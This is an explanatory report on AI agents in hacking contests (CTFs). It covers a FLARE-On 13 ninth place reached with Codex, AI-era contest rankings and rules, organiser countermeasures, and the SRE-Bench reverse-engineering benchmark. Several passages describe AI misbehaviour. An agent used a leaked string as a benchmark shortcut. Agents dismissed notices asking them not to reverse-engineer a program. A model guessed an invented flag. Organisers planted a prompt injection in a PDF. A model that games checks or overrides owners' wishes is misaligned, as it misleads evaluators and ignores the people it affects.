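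So in 2025 a strong player with a good language model still needed nearly five days. Wu reported more help from AI than SuperFashi did for the second puzzle and took about two days longer, a reminder that much depends on the player. Wu also said that small mistakes, such as a script error, could add a lot of time. An agent that runs its own scripts and reads the errors might reduce that delay, but two write-ups and one leaderboard aren't enough to tell by how much.

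If Merket's screenshot of the 2026 leaderboard is genuine, he and the eight players above him all solved the nine puzzles within 8 hours and 34 minutes. A year earlier, the sixth-place player needed around three days.

Easier puzzles, widespread use of AI agents, or both could explain that. Neither gives much support to the idea that RuntimeWire's workflow made the difference, and the eight players ahead of Merket presumably did not run AI newsrooms.

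### Whether Merket could lose ninth place

How much the leaderboard could change after opening night depends on how FLARE-On orders players who have solved the same number of puzzles.

The 2024 rules do not specify how finishers are ranked, and they have little reason to, because every finisher gets the same prize. But several facts suggest that the ranking is by time. In both 2023 and 2025, more than 200 people finished, and everyone who finished in a given year had solved the same puzzles, so a claim to have come sixth makes sense only if something else separates the finishers. An archived 2024 copy of FLARE's contest home page names a single "Current Champion", the player jinmo123. SuperFashi also lists a finishing time with each placing.

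The contest's software is also evidence that FLARE-On ranks players by completion time. The addresses of the 2024 and 2025 contest sites show that they ran on CTFd, a common platform for such competitions. Hackclub FERI, a student club at the University of Maribor in Slovenia, ran a contest on the same platform and broke ties in favour of whoever reached the score first. FLARE-On could have chosen a different rule, but ranking by completion time is the most likely.

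Under that rule, a player who finishes later can't overtake one who has already finished. If Merket solved his ninth puzzle at 3 a.m. and a rival solved hers at 3:05, she would stay behind him for the rest of the contest. His place would have been secure on the first night unless one of a few unusual things happened.

The organisers could disqualify him, which would remove him from the table. If they disqualified someone above him, he would rise to eighth. They could also correct a mistake, for example by crediting a player whose correct flag the site had rejected.

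The bonus challenge that Merket suspected existed could change the standings much more, but only if it carried points. Every player who solved it would then rank above every player who had solved only the nine numbered puzzles. A tie-break based on the time of the last solve would order the leaders by when they solved the bonus, so someone who had finished the numbered puzzles two weeks after Merket could pass him by solving the bonus before he did.

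If each puzzle has a fixed value, everyone who solves all nine gets the same total, even if some puzzles are worth more than others. Some contests lower a puzzle's value as more people solve it, but finishers still tie if the site applies the current value to everyone. A late finisher could gain an advantage only under a less common rule, such as a penalty for wrong submissions, and there is no sign that FLARE-On has such a rule.

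Merket's ninth place was therefore probably more secure than he implied by calling it a "snapshot". The top-ten place he announced on X may have been less secure, because he may not have solved all nine puzzles by then.

### What the rules say about AI

FLARE-On's 2024 rules contain no clause on AI tools. Some organisers have since addressed the matter directly. HFCTF, a Canadian contest, had separate AI and No-AI scoreboards in 2026, according to *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* (dax, 2026). FLARE-On's 2026 rules may include a clause on AI, so the 2024 rules are only a guide to how the organisers might treat Merket's entry.

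Entrants had to be at least 18 in the United States or 21 elsewhere, and each person could register only once. Teams could not win prizes. Using Codex would not make Merket a team under those rules, which deal with people who enter, but help from a friend would be harder to defend.

The clause that could count against Merket is a promise that every answer is "the original work of the participant". On a strict reading, analysis done by Codex was not his work. The clause could also be read more loosely, as only barring players from submitting answers they got from someone else. Codex's output would then belong to the player, just as a decompiler's output does.

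The looser reading fits the rest of the document better. The rules describe the aim as finding "a legal way" to extract the hidden key and do not specify how much of the thinking must be the player's own. They also allow for a flag that a player simply reads in a README. Still, by Merket's account, Codex formed the explanations and tested them, whereas a decompiler translates code. An organiser who wanted the contest to measure human skill could reasonably object to that.

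Two clauses about the puzzle files could also affect anyone who uses a hosted AI model. One prohibits players from using the files on systems connected to the internet. Codex uses models that run on OpenAI's servers, so the computer running it needs an internet connection. A player could keep the puzzle in an isolated virtual machine and have Codex send commands to it from outside, but the results of those commands would still go to OpenAI.

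The other clause forbids players from making the files available over a network to other people or to several computers at once. It is evidently meant to stop players from sharing the puzzles. Sending parts of a file to an AI company for analysis seems different, but the wording does not clearly exempt it.

The organisers probably don't enforce these clauses literally. The same rules forbid players to alter a puzzle unless the puzzle permits it, yet SuperFashi's solution to the fourth puzzle of 2025 included repairing a damaged first byte. Wu openly described using an online decompiler and GPT-5 in that year's contest, and the post, which Wu last updated in January 2026, mentions no objection from the organisers. Unless the rules had changed by then, that is modest evidence that the organisers tolerated AI, but it doesn't show whether they would accept an agent doing nearly everything.

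Under Mandiant's rules, the organisers can disqualify a player at any time if they decide the player has broken the rules, and all their decisions are final. An entry that looked acceptable on opening night could still fail a later review.

### The missing final result

FLARE-On 13 was due to close on 23 October 2026. In 2023 and 2025, the organisers published a count of finishers and the official solutions around the time the contest ended. As of early December 2026, there is no known finisher count, final leaderboard, set of official solutions or write-up by another player for this contest.

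There is thus no public list to check for "merket". Even a Hall of Fame without that name would not disprove the result, since finishers can choose whether to appear in it. Official solutions would let readers compare them with the methods Merket names and judge how hard each puzzle was, though they would not confirm his standing.

The organisers have not commented publicly on AI in the 2026 contest either. Neither their closing post for 2025 nor the notes for the Behind the Binary episode that reviewed that contest mentioned AI. In the episode, the team said that players had mainly asked for more puzzles based on malware. The team was already planning FLARE-On 13 and spoke of players' interest in programs written in Rust, a newer language whose compiled code is often hard to read.

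Google probably has records that would settle when Merket solved each puzzle. The 2024 rules made the organisers' computer the official clock, and a site that unlocks each puzzle only after the previous one is solved has to register every correct flag. If the 2026 site kept the times, its log could replace the timestamped logs that Merket did not publish.

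## How AI agents have changed other hacking contests

When FLARE-On 13 opened, AI agents had been competing in live hacking contests for at least eighteen months. In 2025 they were quick but usually stalled on the hardest puzzles. By spring 2026, players using them were solving every puzzle in whole contests, and organisers had to rank dozens of perfect scores by finishing time.

### Results from 2025

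During 2025, Anthropic entered its AI model Claude in seven security competitions, most of them meant for people. Five were CTFs, for which Anthropic (2025) gave these results:

| Contest | Field | Human help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF | 10,460 teams | A researcher relayed some puzzles by hand | 297th, 32 of 41 challenges |
| Hack The Box's AI vs Human | 161 teams | A researcher started the agent | 30th, 19 of 20 challenges |
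| PlaidCTF | not given | not given | No solves |
| DEF CON qualifier | not given | not given | No solves |
| Airbnb's invitational | about 180 teams | not given | 39th, 15 of 30 challenges |

PicoCTF is aimed at secondary-school students, while PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier attract some of the best players in the world. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, as did about 70% of the teams. In the Airbnb contest, Claude solved 13 challenges within an hour and was in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days.

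Relying on a person could slow Claude down. Its score in PicoCTF rose most slowly while a researcher was copying puzzles into a chat window, and faster once it could use Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. In the contest run by Hack The Box, a company that offers hacking practice and competitions, the researcher started Claude 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new flat. He then went back to unpacking while Claude read the files and submitted flags by itself. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have come 22nd if it had started on time.

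*From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) lists 403 registered teams for that contest, 158 of which solved at least one challenge. Claude's thirtieth place therefore put it in the top 7% of registered teams but only the top 19% of those that solved a challenge.

Agents also did much worse in a broader contest. CAI, an agent built for security work, solved 19 of the 20 challenges in the AI vs Human contest and came 20th. In Hack The Box's Cyber Apocalypse the same year, it solved 20 of 62 and came 859th. The other agents that researchers tracked there solved between two and five.

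In November 2025, Hack The Box gave the same 36 challenges to AI teams and human teams in separate versions of a contest called NeuroGrid. Some challenges had several flags, so there were 45 flags in total. CAI won the AI version with 41, according to Security Boulevard's *The Death of the CTF* (2026). The agent of a player known as 0ca finished fifth with 38.

In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca calls the human role "purely supervisory", which meant starting the agents, noticing when they stopped, and encouraging them to try something else. But five of the 30 solves listed in the write-up came from a "human-in-the-loop" phase, in which 0ca worked interactively with Claude in a code editor. Encouragement is also a form of help, because someone has to decide that an agent has given up too early, though that decision requires no knowledge of assembly language.

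0ca tried Codex for the first time on the last day, and it solved four challenges that were still open, including a hard reverse-engineering one. The best human team solved three challenges that no AI team could, two that involved exploiting flaws in binaries and one about blockchain. None of the challenges 0ca lists as unsolved was in reverse engineering, the category closest to FLARE-On.

### BSidesSF 2026

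BSides San Francisco is a community security conference whose CTF has easy to medium challenges and a first prize of $1,500. In 2025, only the winning team came close to solving every challenge. In 2026, 16 teams solved every challenge, and the least-solved one had 25 solves, according to *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026), a first-hand account by a member of the security consultancy Include Security. Shapira reports 688 teams and 52 challenges.

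The consultant came fifth in 2025, playing alone, and estimated that the same approach without AI would have earned about 75th place in 2026. The estimate can't be checked because the consultant used AI in 2026, but it fits the other figures reasonably well, since a player who left even one of the hardest challenges unsolved could finish behind dozens of teams.

The consultant used an AI-written script to download each challenge into its own folder, then opened several folders in separate windows and started Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in each one. The prompt was "solve this CTF challenge keeping track of progress". The agents ran in a virtual machine that had the usual tools, including a connection to the decompiler Ghidra. The consultant moved between the windows, occasionally suggested a better direction, and worked by hand on a few puzzles that looked interesting.

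This was enough to solve almost every challenge on a $100-a-month subscription, whose weekly usage limit just covered the contest. Merket did not report what his nine solves cost, but the BSidesSF figure shows that solving most of a contest's challenges need not be expensive.

It was not enough for a place in the top ten. Include Security reports that those teams had automated the whole process, with software that watched the contest site for new challenges, started several agents on each one and submitted any flag that appeared in the output. Most challenges fell within minutes of release. The winner, Veria Labs, ran several models on each challenge at once. A small, fast model handled the easy puzzles while a slower one reasoned at length about the hard ones, and a coordinating model passed useful discoveries between them. Sixteen teams had the same score, so speed decided their order.

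At BSidesSF, a one-line prompt solved nearly everything, and the elaborate engineering mostly made the solving faster. If FLARE-On 13 was similar, experience with RuntimeWire's agents could have made Merket faster without being necessary for any of his solves. But late FLARE-On puzzles are probably harder than most at BSidesSF, which limits the comparison. Include Security noted in spring 2026 that agents still could not solve most challenges at the hardest contests, such as DEF CON, on their own. The consultant was also an expert who would have been able to tell a good direction from a bad one.

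The same change appears in picoCTF, a larger contest run by Carnegie Mellon University. Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analysed six years of its data in *Skill or Shortcut?*. In 2026 the contest drew 14,286 participants in 2,978 teams. The top fifty teams all solved every challenge, whereas 1,500 points had separated first place from fiftieth a year earlier. For the median hard challenge, the first solve came 5 minutes after the opening, down from around 40 minutes in 2025. One team finished the ten-day contest in under eight hours, which makes Merket's limit of 8 hours and 34 minutes look less extraordinary.

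Kearns and colleagues could not see which tools anyone used, so they considered explanations other than AI. They judged the challenges as complex as before. Leaked answers usually produce a late burst of solves among weaker teams, but this acceleration began as soon as the contest opened and was strongest among the top teams. AI is the most likely remaining explanation, although the judgement about difficulty comes from the people who run the contest.

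### Hack The Box's comparison of AI and human teams

The best human team at NeuroGrid solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, a report from August 2026, repeats this result alongside figures from a contest the company held for corporate security teams that year. The NeuroGrid result was nine months old by then, and it predates the full clears at BSidesSF.

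Across all active teams at NeuroGrid, those using AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams. Among the top 5% of each group, the ratio fell to 1.69, but the best AI-assisted teams worked three to four times faster.

Shapira gives 120 active teams with AI and 958 without, so the top 5% means about 6 teams in one group and 48 in the other. Because the human-only group was larger, it would produce the best team 89% of the time (958 in 1,078) even if AI made no difference. The 36–32 result between the two groups' winners shows that at least one human-only team outperformed every AI team that weekend, but it is weak evidence that skilled people do better without AI.

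The 2026 figures come from a contest in which teams could register accounts for agents. Fifty-four teams registered 93 accounts, about half of which were active. Of the top 25 teams, 17 had an agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. Hack The Box says this does not prove that agents caused the high placings, since strong teams may be quicker to adopt new tools.

Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, concludes that the teams most in need of help mostly did without it. The account data can't show this, because a player who gets an answer from an agent and types it in personally is counted as a human solve. Merket says he worked this way.

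Full clears rose from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and fifteen in 2026. The median solve came 1,564 minutes into the contest in 2024, 978 minutes in 2025 and 827 minutes in 2026, so about 80% of the speedup had happened by 2025, before the jump in full clears. Better agents could well explain that jump, but the earlier speedup probably has more to do with something else, such as a different mix of challenges or better-prepared teams.

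### What a live result can establish

A live contest is a demanding test in some respects because the organisers write new puzzles, whose solutions a model cannot have memorised, and verify every flag. In CTFusion, a study Shapira describes, agents solved an average of 14.4% of a public collection of old challenges but only 6.3% of the challenges in five live contests. When the researchers gave one agent web access on the old challenges, they found 63 cases of it copying a published flag. Recall is therefore a much less likely explanation when an agent clears a new contest.

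The scoreboard does not record how the person and the AI divided the work. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in contests that allow AI, an organiser can't tell from a flag alone whether the model was capable, the person steered it well, or both. 0ca published most of the agents' logs from NeuroGrid, so readers can look for the moments when a human stepped in, but the only account of Merket's entry is his own summary.

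Nor does a scoreboard show how many people tried the same thing and failed. Suppose that 100 players each set an agent on a contest and that each agent has a 5% chance of clearing it. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or 99.4%

On average five will succeed, and they are the most likely to write about it. A reader who sees only their posts might think the method works every time. Merket's article may give the same false impression, since nobody knows how many FLARE-On players gave Codex the same files and got stuck on the fourth. The picoCTF data are less prone to this bias because they cover everyone who took part.

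Faster times can also have several causes. Hack The Box releases practice machines for players to break into and records who first takes full control of each one. Security Boulevard compares 286 machines from before ChatGPT's launch with 137 from after it. The median time fell by 67% for the hardest tier, from 927 to 303 minutes, and by 27% to 47% for the other three tiers.

But record times were falling by about 16.5% a year over the whole period. The midpoints of the two groups are roughly 4.3 years apart, so a steady fall at that rate would have produced a drop of:

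1 − 0.835⁴·³ ≈ 0.54, or 54%

Only the hardest tier fell by more than that, and its later group contains just 15 machines. AI may have contributed to the trend itself, but this before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that it did.

CTF results are also of little use for judging security work that has no flag at the end. In network defence, opponents adapt and no checker confirms that the network is safe. In a 2026 defence contest for American universities, teams kept networks running while attackers tried to break in. Anthropic's entry had up to 32 agents, and the student teams had eight members each. The agents worked with little help from staff and came seventh of 11, according to The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026). Claude had come sixth of nine in a regional contest of this type in 2025. The two events are not directly comparable, but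 they show no sign of the leap that occurred in CTF results in the same year.

### What a ranking now measures

Many players think open contests have lost their meaning. Kabir's essay *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) is the best-known statement of this view. Kabir had competed since 2021, won Australia's largest CTF several times and played for a team that regularly placed in the top ten of major international contests.

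Kabir accepts tools, which players have always used, but objects that a model can now do the reasoning and write the solution, leaving the person to copy the flag. The ranking in an open online contest then depends on how quickly a team automates the easy and medium puzzles and how much it can spend on AI. Some recruiters use CTF results to judge candidates, and Kabir thinks they can now learn much less from the results.

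In the essay, Kabir argues that even if AI still can't win the hardest contests, agents could affect who competes in them. Players reach those finals through easier qualifying rounds, so if agents decide the qualifiers, fewer of the people who could solve the hard puzzles will get to try them.

Other players think the old skill Kabir sees being lost is being replaced by a new one. *The Death of the CTF*, whose author has played Hack The Box challenges at every level of difficulty, argues that the best competitors always automated repetitive work and that using agents continues this practice. On this view, a contest tests how well someone designs and directs an AI system. In their talk *Chain of Thought F***s everybody*, contest organisers Apvrille and Cauquil (2026) agree that rankings no longer reflect technical skill, but they still defend the players. They argue that it takes knowledge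 to notice when an AI is talking nonsense, and that guiding experts is what any team manager does.

Kabir responds that directing agents doesn't take much skill either, because most of the necessary software is free or an AI can write it. Part of the disagreement is factual and concerns how much difference the person makes once everyone has a good agent.

Cauquil's own puzzle gives a rough indication. It asked players to reassemble a scrambled image file, and their feedback suggested these times:

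| Method | Time to solve |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 3 to 4 hours |
| Person whose AI allowance ran out | 2 to 3 hours |
| AI alone | 30 to 45 minutes |
| AI with human guidance | 15 to 20 minutes |

Human guidance roughly halved the time, but the AI also reached the answer without help, and using AI at all saved far more time than adding guidance did. In the second row, players who ran out of paid usage took several times as long as those who did not, which supports Kabir's complaint about money. These are informal reports on one puzzle, and the players who guided their agents may have been more skilled to begin with.

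This skill could make more difference in the contests of 2025. In Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved at least four times as many challenges as any other agent researchers tracked, so the design of the system around the model, or the choice of model, mattered a great deal. A year later at BSidesSF, teams with very different set-ups finished on the same score. Veria Labs then published its winning agent for anyone to use, which supports Kabir's side of the argument, because an advantage will not last long if rivals can download it.

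Directing agents well probably matters most when a puzzle is just beyond what they can do alone. On easier puzzles, it mainly makes the player faster. A high place on an open scoreboard is still an achievement, but outsiders can no longer tell from it which skill the player has. This is true of Merket's ninth place and the eight places above it.

Kabir also worries about beginners, who used to measure their progress by climbing the scoreboard and now have a reason to use AI before they have learned much. The picoCTF data partly support this concern. Of the players who competed in 2021 and returned in 2022, 84% improved their position relative to the field, compared with 41% of players whose second contest came after 2023. Kearns and colleagues suggest that reliance on AI may have held back some players' learning, but they also note that overtaking others is harder when everyone's scores are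 rising. The later group was almost five times as large and may have included more casual players.

Both sides cite chess, where computers have been stronger than people for decades. *The Death of the CTF* borrows from chess the idea of separate competitions for players with and without AI. Kabir replies that chess stayed healthy because players use engines to prepare but may not consult them during a game.

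### What organisers have tried

In April 2026, RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, tried hard to enforce a ban on AI agents in its hacking contest. Players could ask an AI to explain a general concept but could not give it the challenge files. They also had to submit each flag as soon as they found it, so that a team with several suspiciously quick solves could not claim to have been saving up flags.

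The organisers designed a few puzzles that would take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes but that an AI could solve almost at once. One hid its logic in a web page's styling code. Another calculated the flag from numbers too large for a computer to work out directly, so a solver had to recognise a shortcut from number theory. When a team solved one very quickly, the organisers looked at its other answers and asked for an explanation, rather than disqualifying it.

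Players who had done the work were usually glad to talk about it and had opinions about the puzzle. Most of the other teams the organisers asked for explanations sent immaculately formatted documents that read like AI output, and scripts that still contained status messages typical of a model. But the organisers caught most of the cheats through other evidence. The clearest was a wrong flag that a model had guessed and the player had submitted without checking. It fitted the puzzle's theme, but nobody working through the puzzle could have reached it.

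RITSEC disqualified a little over a hundred of about 800 teams, including 28 of the 36 competing teams from the top fifty on CTFtime, the site that ranks CTF teams worldwide. About twenty teams appealed and one succeeded.

These figures are a poor guide to how common cheating was, because the organisers examined only the highest-placed teams closely. They also don't include careful AI users who avoided detection. Someone who checked each answer, as Merket says Codex did, would not have submitted an invented flag. The write-ups may also become less useful as evidence. 0ca's software already produces a detailed report on each challenge it solves, and a future model may write one that could pass as a student's own. A short conversation with the player would be harder to fake, but organisers would need time to hold hundreds of them.

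CSAW, a student-run security event, has a contest in which teams are expected to use AI. According to Xi and colleagues, the organisers gave credit only for solves backed by complete conversation logs or records of the agent's actions. They read the logs to confirm that the flag followed from the earlier steps, and gave no credit for a sudden jump to the right answer. In 2025, solving challenges made up 30% of the mark, creativity 50% and presentation 20%. Similar logs would settle most of the open questions about Merket's entry, but they do not stop anyone from secretly using AI where a contest forbids it.

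Apvrille and Cauquil list dropping prizes or rankings among possible remedies. FLARE-On suggests that small prizes are not enough, since finishers in 2025 received a canvas bag and strong players still used AI. Removing the ranking would leave nothing to distort, but it would also remove the ladder that Kabir valued. Many people do seem to want puzzles without a race. The 2019 picoCTF had 39,349 participants during the contest, and the site had 115,879 registered users by late 2020, after the organisers reopened it for practice.

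Traps for AI have become less effective. For Ph0wn, a French contest that Apvrille leads, she and Cauquil hid instructions in a PDF that told any AI to give out a fake flag. The instructions fooled most of the chatbots they tried around the end of 2025. They dropped the idea before the contest in March 2026, and later found that an agent with specialised CTF instructions could extract the real flag in 20 minutes using one of the same models, and in four minutes using that model's successor.

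Ph0wn's physical devices were less of an obstacle to AI tools than the organisers had hoped. Because 200 participants were sharing the equipment, the organisers handed out simulators and copies of the device software to shorten the queues, and players gave these to their AI tools. One team used AI to find an accidental flaw in a challenge and solved the challenge without understanding how it was meant to work.

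Bringing the players into one room has produced better results. LakeCTF, which students at the Swiss university EPFL help to run, banned all generative AI in 2026. LakeCTF's *The no-LLM policy* says the organisers will not enforce the ban and will rely on trust. The final brought together 80 players in ten teams for eight hours, with roughly 20 challenges. The scores ranged from 1,843 down to 657 with no ties, according to EPFL (2026), and players said they had enjoyed it more. By contrast, picoCTF had fifty identical scores. Some of the spread at LakeCTF would have appeared anyway because the challenges were hard and time was short, but cheating is also riskier with rivals sitting nearby.

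Kabir's problem with qualifiers remains even when the final is supervised. *TISC @ DEF CON Singapore 2026 finals* (2026), a player's account, describes a final in which 50 people had six hours to solve five challenges on site, one of them involving a small radio device that each player received. The organisers worked to make the challenges difficult for AI, but the players had earned their seats in an online round a month earlier. For a contest as long and as large as FLARE-On, supervision would be practical only for a small final.

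Another approach is to let everyone use AI and change what earns points. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, blames the all-or-nothing scoring of most CTFs, because every team gets the same credit once AI can solve a puzzle. His security company, OtterSec, has committed $100,000 to contests that try alternatives. In June 2026 he ran a reverse-engineering challenge based on a shooting game. Teams had to work out how the game program communicated with its server, then write bots to play against the other teams' bots, and the score depended on how they used what they had learned about the program.

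Debono thought the ranking reflected each team's effort. The teams chose quite different strategies, and one team noticed a weakness in an opponent's bot and used it from a high position on the map. He admits he does not know how to adapt the format to cryptography or web puzzles, and some teams could gain an advantage by exploiting the rules instead of analysing the program.

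## Controlled tests of AI agents on reverse engineering

A leaderboard records what a player and an agent achieved together. Researchers test what agents can do alone, and how often they fail, by running them on a fixed set of binaries without human help. On SRE-Bench, one of the most demanding of these tests, the best score rose sharply in the weeks before FLARE-On 13 opened, so it matters a great deal which model Merket used in Codex.

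### How SRE-Bench works

Spence and colleagues released SRE-Bench in August 2026. Reverse-engineering experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing its 19 programs, which average about 16,900 lines. The programs fall into five groups: network software that uses an encrypted protocol, games, file compressors, simulated malware, and firmware for an invented microcontroller. The team compiled each program in several ways and protected many of the binaries with techniques from a set of 44 that make analysis harder. The benchmark has 262 binaries, each with six automatically graded tasks, for a total of 1,572 tasks.

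In these tasks, the agent must produce a working input or program, not just find a secret text. Each game has six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play, and the agent must supply a sequence of moves that triggers them. For a compressor, the agent gets only the program that packs files and must write one that unpacks them with every byte correct. For malware, it must write a clean-up tool that removes the damage without touching harmless files the graders planted nearby.

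Spence and colleagues took unusual care to avoid contamination. An analyst normally starts with an unknown program, but a model that saw similar source code in training may recognise the program and skip much of the analysis. Even a rough idea of the program's purpose helps. The team therefore based nothing on public projects and keeps the binaries private, running other researchers' models on request. Because their paper could also end up in training data, they replaced the names of important algorithms in it with the names of similar ones.

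While building the benchmark, the team also had agents look for shortcuts in it. In an early build, an agent found a hidden behaviour's internal name in readable text and used it to locate the trigger without any real analysis. The team removed the text and added a check that rejects any build with a similar leak.

### The scores in August and since

In the standard test, every model ran at its highest reasoning setting in the same simple agent software, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. The agents had a decompiler, a debugger and other common tools, but received no feedback on their scores while they worked.

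The first results covered five models. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, gave the best model's figures as 61.4% of the tasks in an average binary and 31.5% of binaries fully solved. That model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Spence and colleagues later added three more models, and the five strongest of the eight now score as follows:

| Model | Binaries graded | Average score | Fully solved | Average cost | Average time |
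|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 92.4% | 82.3% | $13.50 | 18 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 61.4% | 31.5% | $42.50 | 88 min |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 43.0% | 26.9% | $34.70 | 123 min |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 31.8% | 12.5% | $23.60 | 81 min |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 17.0% | 3.8% | $17.80 | 46 min |

These percentages leave out runs that produced nothing to grade. GPT-6 Astra often refused to work on a binary because of its safeguards against hacking. Its 149 full solves are 57% of all 262 binaries. The percentages include none of its runs on games or firmware. GPT-5.6 Sol did not fully solve any game, so the binaries left out for GPT-6 Astra may have been harder than average.

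Tests at OpenAI and Anthropic ran without those safeguards or any budget limit. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 88.0% of binaries per attempt, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same conditions. On games alone, the figures were about 68% and 13%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 82.1% overall. The August result of 31.5% therefore no longer represents the limit of what agents can do. Both companies have since released newer models with no known SRE-Bench results.

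Merket could have had access to GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model's testing and safety, is dated 3 September, three weeks before the contest. OpenAI said in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. If he used it, he may have run into the same refusals.

The reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before acting, could matter as much as the choice of model. In the tests without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol fully solved 5.8% of binaries per attempt at the medium setting and 55.8% at the maximum. Merket did not report which setting he used.

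### Why successes cluster

The average score is the mean number of tasks solved per graded binary, as a share of six. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 3.69 tasks in an average binary. Suppose that each task had the same 61.4% chance of success, independent of the others:

- chance of solving all six: 0.614⁶ ≈ 0.054, or 5.4%
- chance of solving none: 0.386⁶ ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

It solved all six in 31.5% of binaries and none in 16.1%. Its successes and failures were each concentrated in particular binaries.

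Some kinds of program were easier for GPT-5.6 Sol than others. On *SRE Bench* (2026), a leaderboard from the AI-testing company Vals AI, it fully solved 66% of the network-protocol binaries, 44% of the compressors and 8% of the malware. The tasks also depend on one another. The six archives for each compressor are cumulative, so an unpacker that can handle the last one can also handle the other five.

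Games went differently, with GPT-5.6 Sol averaging 3.52 tasks out of six and never solving all six. Vals AI also plots individual runs without labelling the model, but the average of the game scores matches GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 34 of the 63 game runs, the agent found exactly four hidden behaviours. The designers made some behaviours much harder than others, so the agent probably missed the same one or two repeatedly. An agent like that would do well in most of a contest such as FLARE-On and then get stuck for good.

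Trying again helped less than one might expect. In the tests without safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol had four attempts at each binary and succeeded at least once on 68.7% of them. If its attempts had been independent, the figure would have been:

1 − 0.442⁴ ≈ 0.96, or 96%

GPT-6 Astra solved 260 of the 262 binaries (99.2%) at least once in four attempts. But on 69 of them it produced both complete and incomplete solutions, and the test did not measure whether it could tell which were complete. A contest player needs that skill less, because the website checks every flag.

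### Size, familiarity and protection

To see what made the benchmark hard, Spence and colleagues gave two models three compression programs, each compiled in the same eight ways, without protection.

| Program | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| New program of about 1,100 lines | 8 of 8, $0.90, 4.5 min | 8 of 8, $1.60, 7 min |
| Public program with about 200 lines changed | 8 of 8, $2.19, 9.9 min | 8 of 8, $2.78, 10.8 min |
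| SRE-Bench compressor | 7 of 8, $31.45, 94.6 min | 3 of 8, $24.37, 97.4 min |

A small program can evidently be easy for a model even when it is new to the model. The second row suggests that a familiar program is also easy, even after some changes. It is harder to say how much of the jump in the third row comes from unfamiliarity, because the SRE-Bench compressor is also complex, combining six modified algorithms with custom error correction. Comparing it with an equally complex public program would separate the effects of unfamiliarity and complexity.

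Protection considerably lowered most models' scores. An analyst can defeat an ordinary debugger check by overwriting the jump that follows it. SRE-Bench's protections instead use the check's result to calculate a decryption key, so there is no jump to overwrite. If a debugger is attached, the key is wrong and the code decrypts to nonsense. On otherwise identical builds, these protections cut GPT-5.6 Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra's average fell by only 0.10, though each point cost 1.5 times as much.

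The team also tried using notices to politely ask AI agents not to reverse-engineer the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 dismissed the notices in a single step. In one set-up, the notice even helped an agent find the protected code.

A compiler can optimise a program by rearranging its code to run faster, and can copy library code into the binary, which gives the solver more to sort through. Both slow down human analysts but had little effect on the four strongest models. Removing function names had more effect. It lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71% and those of three of the stronger models by 10% to 15%, but did not lower GPT-6 Astra's score.

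DAPLab took the small effect of optimisation as a sign that agents match patterns instead of reasoning about what the code means. The weaker models' dependence on names fits that explanation. But an agent that could follow machine instructions well would also cope with optimised code, and this explanation seems to fit GPT-6 Astra's results better.

### Where agents fail on contest puzzles

*Towards LLM-Resistant Software Protection* gives more direct evidence that agents can work from machine instructions. Nishizaka, Fujiwara and colleagues gave three agents 24 reverse-engineering puzzles from 2025 contests. They ran the tests in December 2025 and presented the results in February 2026 at a workshop of NDSS, a computer-security conference. Each agent had up to three attempts at each puzzle, and the researchers discarded any run in which the agent had looked up a published solution.

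ChatGPT-5.2 Pro solved 19 puzzles, Claude Code 15 and Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex, 14. The researchers then took the decompiler away from Claude Code and Codex. Neither agent solved fewer puzzles without it. Codex still solved 14 and Claude Code solved 17, though that gain could be chance. In the logs, agents used the decompiler mainly to find their way around a program, then read the assembly language itself.

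The researchers recorded a median time of just under 12 minutes for the puzzles Codex solved with a decompiler, and the longest took 46 minutes. Merket's average of at most 57 minutes per puzzle is unremarkable by comparison, although the researchers' puzzles were all small Linux programs and FLARE-On's tend to be Windows programs.

Nishizaka and colleagues describe an agent's work as a three-stage loop. The agent observes by running tools and collecting evidence, comprehends by forming a theory of how the program works, and plans its next step. They read the logs of failed runs to see where the loop broke down under different kinds of protection.

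| Protection | What it does | Stage it mainly disrupts | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Hides code until it runs, or blocks debuggers | Observe | Long runs in which the agent loses track of earlier evidence |
| Complication | Makes the checker's structure much harder to follow | Comprehend | The agent applies a familiar method that does not fit |
| Misdirection | Plants decoy code or misleading names | Comprehend | The agent accepts a false clue as fact |

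The agents often got past ordinary concealment. They copied unpacked code out of memory and patched a check that shut the program down when it detected a debugger. But in one puzzle they never found a workable way to debug the program, and all of them failed. No human team had solved that puzzle during the contest either.

Complexity and misdirection more often led agents to waste time. One cipher had the structure of a well-known method but used constants resembling those of two others, and in several runs agents pursued the wrong cipher. Agents also tended to stick with a plan after it had repeatedly failed. On a puzzle with heavily rearranged control flow, some kept using a technique that tracks every possible path through a program, even though there were now too many paths to manage.

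A person watching could sometimes correct such a mistake without reading any assembly language. Codex misunderstood what the supplied files were for and so failed a Google contest puzzle that 36% of the active teams had solved. One sentence of explanation might have been enough.

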